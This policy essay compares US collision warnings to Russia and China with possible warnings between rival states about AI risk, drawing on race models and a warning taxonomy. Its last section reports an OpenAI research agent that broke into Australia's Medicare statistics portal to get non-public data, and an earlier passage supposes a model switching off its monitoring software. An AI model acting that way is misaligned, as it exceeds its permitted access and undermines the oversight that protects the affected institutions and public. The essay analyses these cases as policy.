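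The waves came from the angles of the orbits. Cosmos 1408's orbit was tilted by 82.3° to the equator, and many satellites that photograph the Earth use orbits tilted by about 97.7°. Two orbital planes normally cross along a single line, so objects at the same height can meet at only two places. But because these two angles add up to 180°, the planes can line up so that the satellites and the fragments travel around the same track in opposite directions. They can then meet anywhere along it, at about 15 km/s. The Earth's bulge turns the planes in opposite directions by roughly 1° a day each, so a given satellite meets the cloud this way about every six months.

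SpaceX moved its satellites 1,700 times because of Russia's test, more than for any earlier event, according to Wccftech's *Starlink Moved Its Satellites 1,700 Times To Evade Russian Missile Debris* (2022). The debris also threatened China, which had no dispute with Russia. On 18 January 2022 a fragment passed Tsinghua Science, a small Chinese research satellite, at a reported distance of less than 15 m. Global Times' *Following ‘extremely dangerous rendezvous’ between Russian space debris and Chinese satellite* (2022) reports that a debris centre run by CNSA issued the warning about the encounter. Jonathan McDowell told SpaceNews that Chinese tracking was very unlikely to be accurate to better than 100 m, so China could probably claim reliably only that the fragment came "within a few hundred meters".

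### Warnings to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials suspended direct talks with Moscow about space, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Russia's Ukraine invasion has escalated a brewing battle over space*. The collision warnings continued, and General Whiting of Space Command confirmed in April 2024 that both Russia and China still received them. He told the same reporters that China had deployed jammers, lasers and anti-satellite weapons, so he evidently saw no contradiction between preparing to fight a country and warning it of collisions.

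No later public statement appears to name Russia. Ars Technica's July 2025 article *Ars spoke with the military's chief orbital traffic cop* describes warnings to foreign operators as routine but does not list the countries. It is unknown how many warnings Russia has received since the invasion, or what its controllers did with them.

It made sense to suspend the talks but continue the warnings, because stopping the warnings would have raised the chance of another debris cloud. Suspending the talks expressed disapproval with little harm to American satellites.

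A Russian satellite that comes close on purpose is a different problem. Ars Technica's *US Space Command* (2026) reports that Whiting said in April 2026 that Russia was now fielding operational anti-satellite weapons. He was almost certainly referring to the Nivelir programme, which has launched four satellites to shadow American spy satellites. In October 2026 a Russian military satellite approached one operated by ICEYE US, a commercial radar company. RUSI's *Checkmate* discusses an approach to another ICEYE satellite, whose images Ukraine uses, and suggests that Russia may want to intercept or jam its data.

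Collision screening measures distance but not intent, so a satellite shadowing another can trigger the same alert as a piece of debris. Because the shadowing satellite's controllers already know where it is, a full warning would tell them only that the United States had noticed it and how precisely US sensors had tracked it. A short notice of the time and predicted distance would reveal much less, and it could still be useful because satellites flying this close can also collide by accident.

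### The weapons of 2026

In September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, disclosed for the first time that the United States operated weapons in orbit, but he did not say what they were. Baptista (2026) reports in *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* that China urged Washington to halt its military build-up in space.

China fired its own weapon in late October. Reuters first reported the test on 1 December, citing four unnamed people, and The Straits Times also ran the report, as *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed that a test had taken place. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of one, declined to say whether China had weapons in space, and repeated that China opposes putting them there.

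Three days later, Reuters added that a satellite called Shiyan-33, about the size of an SUV, had fired a projectile towards a missile launched from Earth (also published in The Straits Times as *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, 2026). China had launched the satellite in March and described its work as research on the space environment. On 5 December Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said publicly that he was "surprised by the brazenness" of the test but not by the capability, according to *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026). Paparo also said that China had launched the missile to disguise the satellite's shot. The missile may therefore have been a target, a distraction or both.

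Paparo called China's test the first use of a weapon from space. ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) describes it more cautiously as the first of its kind for China. The United States had earlier accused Russia of firing a projectile in orbit.

#### Whether the October test made debris

The test probably left little or no debris that matters. Two of the four people who described the test said it had not created a debris field that would endanger other spacecraft, and ABC News reports that it was probably not explosive. Trevithick and Altman (2026) point out in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* that a country can fire a projectile in orbit without hitting anything.

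Even if the projectile hit the missile, it might have done limited harm. A missile on its way up or down moves too slowly to stay in orbit, so most of its fragments would fall back within the hour. The projectile is a greater concern because it started at orbital speed, and pieces of it could have stayed up for weeks or longer. Nobody has said publicly whether it struck the missile. The claim that the test was clean comes from unnamed officials, and no tracking organisation seems to have published a count of fragments.

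If they are right, China demonstrated a weapon that could threaten satellites but added almost nothing to the danger that the warnings address. In the payoff test, relative gains then count for more and disclosure becomes more damaging, while the harm from debris stays the same. That harm may grow for the United States, because its Golden Dome missile defence programme aims to put hundreds or thousands of interceptors in orbit, and debris could hit those too.

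### Whether tension strengthens or weakens the case

Whiting has compared the warnings to the Cold War channels through which Washington and Moscow tried to prevent misunderstandings. On this view, they matter more as relations worsen, because each side becomes more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Recent manoeuvres could easily have led to such mistakes. The Straits Times' *US, China arm for space warfare* (2026) describes how in September 2025 an American military satellite flew close to a British one while a suspected Chinese spy satellite passed 83 km below. Three experts with military backgrounds thought the operation was meant as a signal to Beijing. If debris had disabled the Chinese satellite that day, Chinese officers would have had an obvious reason to suspect the United States.

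The opposing argument is that a warning helps an enemy keep its military satellites working. A satellite that avoids a collision because of an American e-mail could later guide a missile to an American ship. Whiting told Defense One that China had tripled its fleet of reconnaissance and surveillance satellites since 2018 and used them to build a "kill web" for finding and targeting American and allied forces in the Pacific.

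This is a serious moral and political objection, but few satellites are at stake. Burke (2023) estimates in *The PLA’s New Base for Space Situational Awareness* that China probably receives at least a couple of hundred American warnings a week. At 200 a week, it would receive 2,600 during a three-month war. Suppose each warning concerned a separate approach with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, and China could avoid no collisions without the warnings. If the United States withheld all 2,600, China would lose about a quarter of a satellite on average, out of a fleet of more than 1,500. If the average chance were 1 in 1,000, it would lose two or three.

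The true loss would be lower, because many of the messages are probably updates about the same approach, and Chinese trackers would detect some of the dangerous approaches themselves. American commanders also could not choose which Chinese satellites were lost. A weather satellite would be as likely to be hit as a spy satellite of the same size in the same orbit, and its fragments might destroy an American satellite. Jamming a particular satellite at a particular hour would achieve far more and leave no debris.

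If the warnings save so few Chinese satellites, they also prevent few debris clouds in any three months, which limits the case for continuing them. Over a short period, the decision therefore depends mostly on what the messages reveal and whether they could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Both change a great deal between peace, crisis and war.

### Peace, crisis and war

The table sets out one way to adapt the service. Neither government has published such a plan.

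| | Peace | Crisis | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellites** | All, including military ones | All, with most care for crewed spacecraft and satellites that support nuclear forces | Crewed and civil spacecraft, and military ones only if their debris would endanger important satellites |
| **Data** | Full messages for registered operators, basic alerts for others | Basic alerts, plus the orbit of the approaching debris so that the rival can check it | Time, object and rough distance |
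| **Channel** | E-mail, Space-Track and public alerts | A staffed military contact who must confirm receipt, with the embassy as a backup | Public notices or a neutral country |

In peacetime there is little reason to exclude military satellites from collision warnings. They break up like any others, and excluding them would force American officers to decide which Chinese satellites are military. A weapon test, particularly one that makes no debris, is a poor reason to start excluding them. If the United States wants to punish a rival for a test, it can refuse other cooperation that does less to protect American satellites.

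#### In a crisis

A warning could do the most good in a crisis, when it also matters more than usual who receives it. Burke describes a Chinese military unit, Base 37, that tracks foreign objects in space, runs an internal collision warning system, and helps decide whether trouble with a Chinese military satellite has a natural or a human cause. A warning that reached this unit before a collision would go directly to people whose judgement could calm or inflame a crisis.

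Burke suggests that the United States might ask for a specific confirmation when the risk is high. She thinks China receives too many messages to answer each one, which may explain part of its long silence. A request that comes only a few times a year would be easier to meet, and a missing reply would mean more. The two sides would have to agree on this in calm times, because a new request from a hostile military could look like a trick.

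Deciding what data to send is difficult because China would need enough to check the prediction but could use the most detailed messages to study American sensors. Sending the orbit of the debris is a reasonable compromise. China could use it to find the object with telescopes, while the United States withheld the more revealing covariance and tracking record. Without the covariance, Chinese analysts would have to estimate the probability of collision themselves.

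#### In a war

Sharing detailed warnings becomes much riskier in war. If China jammed or bombed an American radar, larger uncertainties, fewer observations or older tracking in later messages would help Chinese planners judge whether the attack had worked. They could also learn something if the messages suddenly stopped. The United States could avoid both problems by switching to notices without these details at the start of a conflict, before any sensor was damaged.

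The law already allows such a change, since the Secretary of Defense may share only what serves American security. The Commerce Department's public alerts are harder to keep from an enemy, because officials would have to remove that country's satellites from the website or withhold the alerts from allies and neutral countries as well.

Crewed spacecraft deserve an exception. Warning a Chinese space station reveals little, because the station's orbit is public, and losing its crew to an accident could widen the war. In 2021, China invoked the Outer Space Treaty's duty to report dangers to astronauts, so objecting to such warnings or withholding its own would be awkward.

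A more practical obstacle is that the sensors would be needed for other work in wartime. The military already puts its own needs and crewed spacecraft first, and during a war it would use its radars to look for missiles and hostile satellites. If the fighting destroyed satellites, there would be more close approaches and less capacity to track them. Even a country determined to keep warning everyone might be able to warn only of the most dangerous approaches.

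### China's own tracking network

The value of an American warning also depends on how well China can track objects in space itself. Burke found that Base 37's first priorities were a more accurate Chinese catalogue, collision warnings and better tracking of perceived threats, including Starlink satellites. The base probably has stations or other facilities in at least nine Chinese provinces and cities.

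China lacks a worldwide network of ground radars. It partly compensates with sensors in space and telescopes adapted to low orbits, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *China’s Commercial SSA Company and “TLE Localization”*. The US Air Force institute also reports that one Chinese company aims to replace American orbital data with Chinese data by 2028. Another company plans a 156-satellite network, Star Eye, to track debris and issue collision warnings. Yicai Global's *China to Launch 'Star Eye' Satellite Network for Space Debris Warnings* says launches were due to begin in the first half of 2026.

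As China's tracking improves, each American warning becomes less useful. Suppose the warnings would avert half of all collisions if China had no sensors. If China detects and avoids 80% of the dangers by itself, the warnings can help only with the remaining 20%, so they avert 10% of all collisions. The benefit to the United States falls in the same proportion, but each warning still reveals as much about American sensors. At some point it would be sensible for the United States to stop sending detailed messages about low risks and send only the serious warnings.

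It also allows warnings to flow both ways. For years, NASA's notes to China said that NASA would move and asked China to hold still. In October 2025, CNSA told NASA that it would move and asked NASA to hold still. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* presents this as an indirect sign that Chinese tracking is now good enough to find such approaches and coordinate with other operators.

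#### Two predictions of the same approach

Two networks can also check each other. If their errors are independent, the combined uncertainty σ of two estimates follows from

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

The close approach in the earlier example had a combined radius of 10 m, a predicted miss distance of 200 m and uncertainties of 100 m and 50 m, giving a collision probability of about 1.4 in 1,000. If Chinese trackers reach the same miss distance with equally good but independent data, combining the two sets of data reduces the uncertainties to about 71 m and 35 m, and the probability falls to about 1 in 2,700. Neither side has to build a new sensor. The gain is smaller if both use the same poor forecast of air density.

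Disagreement between the two sides' predictions is also useful. If one side predicts a miss of 200 m and the other 900 m, and both claim to be accurate to 100 m, at least one has made a mistake, such as overlooking a manoeuvre. In a crisis, a Chinese network could confirm that the debris in an American warning exists. This addresses much of the worry that a false warning might disguise an attack.

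But a second catalogue can also cause disputes. Burke expects that China could use its own data to challenge the American catalogue, and that observing American satellites more closely could make China more distrustful. China and Russia have also worked together on tracking debris since at least 2018, so data given to one might reach the other. Some disputes would not affect safety. Analysts put the chance of a collision in April 2021 at either one in five or one in fifty, but even the lower figure was 200 times the usual limit for moving a satellite. Disagreements are dangerous near that limit, when one operator sees a reason to move and the other does not.

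The two countries could prepare for these by comparing their predictions for satellites that carry laser reflectors, whose positions scientists measure to within centimetres. Each side would learn how far to trust the other's predictions without sharing its raw measurements, though it would also reveal how accurate its own tracking is.

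## Which parts of this reasoning hold for AI risk

Artificial intelligence could also create a danger that starts in the United States or China and harms the other country. A government that learned of such a danger would have to decide, as with satellites, whether a warning would prevent enough harm to outweigh what its rival would gain from it.

Six conditions make that choice easy for most collision warnings. Debris from a collision would harm the country that sends the warning. The recipient wants to avoid the collision and can move its satellite within hours. Trackers can estimate the danger, and the warning adds little to the recipient's power and takes little effort to send.

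Whether AI meets these conditions depends on the kind of risk. An accident is a malfunction in a system already in use, such as software that analyses intelligence mistaking an exercise for an attack. Misuse by third parties means criminals or terrorists use AI to do harm that neither government wants. Loss of control means a very capable system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. The table gives a rough judgement for each.

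| Condition | Collision | AI accident | AI misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm reaches the country that warns | Yes, through debris | Sometimes | Often | Yes, in the worst cases |
| The recipient wants to avoid it | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, if it believes in the danger |
| The recipient can act at once | Usually | Often, by switching the system off | Partly | Only by delaying its own work |
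| The information adds little to its power | Yes | Usually | Not if it explains the attack | Not if it includes useful methods |
| Experts can measure the danger | Roughly | Often, by testing | Poorly | Hardly at all |
| Disclosure is cheap | Mostly | Yes, outside the military | Sometimes | Rarely |

### Harm that crosses borders

AI risk most resembles debris in the first two conditions. Analysts told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the kind of extinction some critics fear would devastate both the United States and China, and that terrorist attacks using AI could endanger both. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a smaller example from ordinary software. Criminals stole and used cyberweapons that the US government had developed, which endangered people around the world, including Americans, much as the debris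 from Fengyun-1C endangered China as well as other countries.

A warning about an AI accident is the closest match to a collision warning. Engineers can often reproduce a failure and measure how often it happens, and the recipient can restrict the system the same day. Learning that a product fails under certain conditions does little to help anyone build a better one. But some accidents would harm only the country being warned, and the country that warns then gains little except goodwill. It is also harder to decide whether to warn a rival about a military system. A government might be glad if a rival's targeting software failed in battle, but not if the rival's missile warning software gave a false alarm.

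Warnings about misuse are difficult because they can teach the recipient how to cause harm. A description of how criminals used AI to attack a power grid would help the recipient defend its own grid, but it could also help the recipient attack someone else's. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* criticises AI companies for hoarding safety results but accepts that they should sometimes withhold findings with both harmful and protective uses. A warning can leave out the method and name only the weakness that needs fixing, although naming the weakness sometimes reveals the method.

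### Disagreement about the size of the danger

Trackers can check their collision forecasts by watching two objects pass each other and, over many years, by comparing the number of collisions with the number they expected. Nobody can check forecasts of losing control over advanced AI this way, because there is no record of such disasters to count.

Estimates of AI risk therefore differ far more than estimates of satellite collision risk. ABC News reports that in September 2026 a leading safety researcher at the American AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at 10%. The same month, President Trump compared such fears to a series of "hoaxes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

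This disagreement affects what kind of game the two countries are playing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It cites researchers who instead see a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other.

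Both descriptions can be right, at different levels of risk. Suppose a country gets 100 if it alone builds superintelligence safely, −40 if only its rival does, 60 if both pause, and −1,000 if there is a disaster. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and a disaster is twice as likely as when only one races. The table gives the average result for country A.

| Chance of disaster if one races / both race | Both pause | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | A's best choice |
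|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 4% | 60 | 78 | −59 | −11 | Race, whatever B does |
| 5% / 10% | 60 | 45 | −88 | −73 | Do the same as B |
| 10% / 20% | 60 | −10 | −136 | −176 | Pause, whatever B does |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a trust dilemma. In the third, each side would stop even if the other continued. A convincing warning could therefore do more for AI than for satellites. A collision warning only helps to avoid one accident, but evidence that raised both countries' estimates from the first row to the second would make mutual restraint stable.

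*Some Simple Economics of AGI* arrives at a prisoner's dilemma by assuming instead that a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any slowdown for safety then makes a country less secure, so both sides reduce safety to a minimum. The formula leaves out the shared harm from a disaster, which is what would make a warning worth sending. The justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk while losing control of AI is a future one, and some governments may well think this way.

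Disagreement about whether a system is safe is dangerous even among careful developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. Sharing evidence could correct a developer that has missed something, but it would not stop one that understood the danger and chose to take the risk.

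### When acting on a warning means falling behind

A satellite operator who acts on a collision warning uses a little fuel, whereas an AI developer who learns that its next system might escape its control may have to delay the system for months while rivals continue.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh study when two competing firms would slow down out of self-interest in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, each firm can set its speed anywhere from zero to one and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike and permanently end both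 firms' profits.

If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable but pacing is, meaning that the leading firm stops at a chosen point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. In between, either pattern can last. For two equal firms at the threshold, pacing pays at least as well as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)·(α − β),

where λ is the yearly risk from racing and α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both go at full speed. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, λ must be at least 10% a year. A 10% chance of disaster over ten years is only about 1% a year. At that level, firms would prefer to race unless safety research advanced at about 95% of full speed.

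Those firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society, as governments presumably would. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience for profits, the harm that falls on others, and the contest to be first. A warning can change a developer's view of the danger, but it doesn't reduce the value of coming first.

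The party that most needs a warning may also be the least willing to slow down. In an experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponents had just done. A laboratory game with small stakes is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that a warning works better if the sender is visibly careful too.

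#### Why a rival might not believe the warning

The United States gained no advantage over China by asking a Chinese operator to move a satellite. But an American warning that led Chinese AI developers to stop work for six months would extend an American lead whether or not the danger was real, so Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a trick.

Suppose the recipients of a US warning initially thought there was a 5% chance that a certain way of training AI was dangerous, and expected the United States to warn them if it was. If they think the United States would also send a false warning half the time when there is no danger, the warning raises their estimate only to about 10%. If they expect false warnings just 2% of the time, the warning raises their estimate to over 70%.

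American developers could make the warning more believable by stopping the same work themselves, or by sending evidence that Chinese researchers could test. The two sides might still read the evidence differently. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

### What the race models assume and find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1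 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others do. If no team knows its own capability or the others', the chance of a disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(e·n), or zero if μ is at least e·n. The next table applies the model's formulas to μ = 1.

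| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these examples of an AI race, more enmity and more teams both make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows anything about any team's capabilities, including its own. Developers may discover a danger by building a system that shows it. In that case, a detailed warning would reveal to a rival roughly how advanced the sender's work was, much as the covariance in a collision warning shows how well American sensors can track an object.

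In the model, when everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is far enough ahead can therefore be completely safe and still win. This gives some support to President Trump's argument in September 2026 that winning the race would help address the risks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). But the leader in the model has no other use for its spare lead, since winning by more brings no extra reward, whereas a real company could use it to go faster.

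#### Adding luck

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20. States have little reason to neglect safety when neglecting it hardly improves their chances of winning, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

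Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. Two states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but both cut corners if they learn that they are close. In one of the paper's examples, a race is safer when each state knows the other's capability if m is below about 6, and riskier above that. Openness is therefore most useful early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress has been much faster since then, so the more decisive stage may now describe AI better.

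Secrecy can backfire too. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets might have hundreds by 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four, it had 40 itself, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the Soviets might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing their true capabilities.

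The first version of the model also assumes that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If the loser's technology can cause one too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care. Each state then chooses half as much safety as before if enmity is at its maximum, neither state knows its capability, both contribute equally to the risk, and neither was already choosing maximum safety. This second version is probably closer to AI, since both countries use the technology and either could cause an accident.

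### How safety help can speed up a race

In these models, each side decides how careful to be, but neither can help the other. A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how such help could go wrong. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e is 0.5. The leader then finds a method that halves how much safety lowers its score, so that its score becomes c − s/2.

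| What happens to the method | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has it | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader keeps it secret | 1 | 0% |
| The leader gives it to its rival | 0.8 | 20% |

If the leader keeps the method secret, its rival can overtake it only by cutting safety below 0.3. The rival would then have less than a 30% chance of success, which is worth less to it than the 0.5 it gets from the leader's safe victory. If the leader shares the method, the rival could overtake a fully safe leader while keeping its own safety at almost 0.6, which makes the attempt worthwhile. The leader then has to cut its own safety to deter the rival. At maximum enmity, sharing makes no difference, because the rival would take almost any risk to win even without the method.

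The main difference between AI safety help and a collision warning is that safety help can also help a rival compete. A method that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, so a rival that receives it can advance further and faster for the same effort. Moving a satellite out of the way of debris gives China no such advantage. The example assumes, however, that only the winner's system can fail. If Chinese systems could cause a disaster even while the United States led, making them safer would have a direct benefit, which could outweigh the effect on the race.

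#### Safer systems and bolder rivals

Safety help can also persuade a country to take a risk it would have avoided, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. Suppose a country can wait, which is worth 60, or use a new technology now, which is worth 100 if it works and nothing if it causes a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the country waits. If a rival's advice cuts that chance to 30%, using the technology is worth 70 on average, so the country goes ahead and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 30%.

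The same advice helps when hostility is higher. If the country expects its rival to win while it waits, waiting might be worth only 40, so it would use the technology even at a 50% risk. Cutting the risk to 30% then makes everyone safer. This matches the surprising result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that advances in safety reduce the overall risk more reliably when enmity is high. Bitter rivals who are racing anyway have less caution for the help to undermine. A large enough improvement in safety reduces the risk whether hostility is high or low.

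*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a forum post ("p doom" is the probability of an AI catastrophe), argues that reckless developers may reject even convincing safety research because applying it costs them money. If only cautious developers adopt an expensive safeguard, they could fall behind the reckless ones. Acting on a collision warning does not put a satellite operator at a similar disadvantage. This objection is strongest against safeguards that make AI systems slower or less useful. The argument about speeding up a rival is strongest when a safeguard makes systems better, so the same safeguard is unlikely to have both problems to the same degree.

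#### Warnings and methods

Most of this reasoning concerns methods for making AI safer. Evidence of a danger has a different effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk makes pacing easier to sustain, and so does faster safety research. Help that only makes it less dangerous to be ahead of safety research makes pacing harder to sustain. In the earlier example, the firms did better by pacing if the yearly risk was at least 10%. If a safeguard cut the risk from 12% to 5%, both firms would do better by racing, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be 39%. They would have avoided that risk altogether by pacing at the threshold.

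A government that wants to slow a race therefore has more reason to share proof that a system can escape control than to share a partial remedy. But the models provide little evidence about the long-term effect of sharing research. Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed of safety research in advance, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same rate. If sharing made safety research much faster, sharing could favour restraint even if it also helped a rival build better systems.

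The sender could also ask for restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can sometimes last without outside enforcement, but unlike an emergency warning, it requires each side to keep checking that the other is complying. Secrecy makes this checking harder, and Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the more tempting it is to break away from pacing.

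American policy in late 2026 reflects both the shared interest and the rivalry. In September the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A day after the agreement, Trump ruled out combining the two countries' AI efforts, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." At talks in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

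Trump's objection makes sense for sharing model designs and training methods, which would help China catch up. It is much weaker for warning China that a widely used system has a dangerous fault, because the United States could do that without giving China the means to build a better system.

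## What a warning to a rival about AI could contain

How much a warning about AI helps a rival depends mostly on what is in it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same worry about joint safety research and lists four dangers. The research could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

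Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could work together fairly safely on ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a company used. They think shared procedures, including common standards for reporting incidents, are also fairly safe because writing down what both sides already know reveals little. They see more risk in sharing infrastructure and developing tests together. They base these views on judgement rather than measurement, and leave the benefits of each kind of cooperation to later work.

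A warning is a single message rather than a research programme, so it is more useful to sort the information by what the recipient could do with it. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Information | Who could act on it | How soon | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident under way | Whoever runs the affected network | Minutes to hours | What the sender's system did, and that the sender noticed |
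| Software flaw | The software's maker, then its users | Days to weeks | A way into every system without the repair |
| Dangerous behaviour found in testing | Developers and users of similar systems | Hours to restrict a system, months to retrain it | Something about what the sender's newest system can do |
| Test method | Developers and government testers | Weeks to months | Which abilities worry the sender, and sometimes how to bring them out |
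| Training method | Developers | Months, usually with their next system | Part of how the sender builds its systems |

Apart from software flaws, the information a rival needs most urgently is also the least useful for building better AI.

### Flaws, behaviours and methods

A warning about a software flaw, like one about misuse, can help an attacker as well as a defender. If an American AI system found a flaw in a program that controls water pumps in both countries, Chinese hackers could use the warning to attack any American utility that had not yet installed the fix. The sender can reduce this danger by telling the software's maker first and everyone else once a fix is ready. If only Chinese systems have the flaw, American intelligence agencies may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it themselves.

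A notice about dangerous behaviour can describe what a system did, and under what conditions, without explaining how its developer built it. If an American model switched off the software that monitored it, Chinese developers who received a notice could check their own models for the same behaviour. The notice might still reveal something about how advanced the American model was.

How quickly the recipient can respond depends on who holds the model. A company can restrict a model on its own servers within hours. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the Trump administration pressured Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded.

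Test methods can be riskier to share than they look. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that the same techniques can improve the model in ordinary use. For example, researchers found that language models solved many problems much better when told to "think step by step", and some developers later built that instruction into their products. A scored test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone who wants that skill measure their progress. Tests for false or biased answers are much less risky to share.

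Training methods, such as the use of people's ratings of a model's answers, help a competitor most, for the reasons set out in the race models. But Bucknall and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, and the devices did not make a bomb any more powerful. The closest equivalent in AI would be a safeguard outside the model, such as a reliable way to cut off its access to a network.

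### How Australia learned of a break-in

In 2026, an incident notice from an American company took almost three months to reach the government of an allied country, even though this should be the easiest kind of warning to send. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament.

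OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, asked an internal agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian institution, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

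| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies have been told | About 19 September | 92 |

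OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which explains part of the first delay. It may have needed some of the next 29 days to work out what the agent had done. But 83 of the 92 days passed before anyone in Australia could have known. A hotline between Washington and Canberra would have shortened that period only if OpenAI had told Washington sooner.

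The email was fairly good. It explained that outsiders could make the server carry out instructions without a password, and listed what the agent had read and created. It said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tips from the public. Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre, yet almost 36 hours passed before a routine daily check of the inbox found it.

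The flaw was still there when testers confirmed it, so anyone else who found it could have used it for 88 days. If the chance of that were 0.5% a day (an invented figure), it would be about 36% over the whole period and 1.5% over the three days a satellite operator typically gets.

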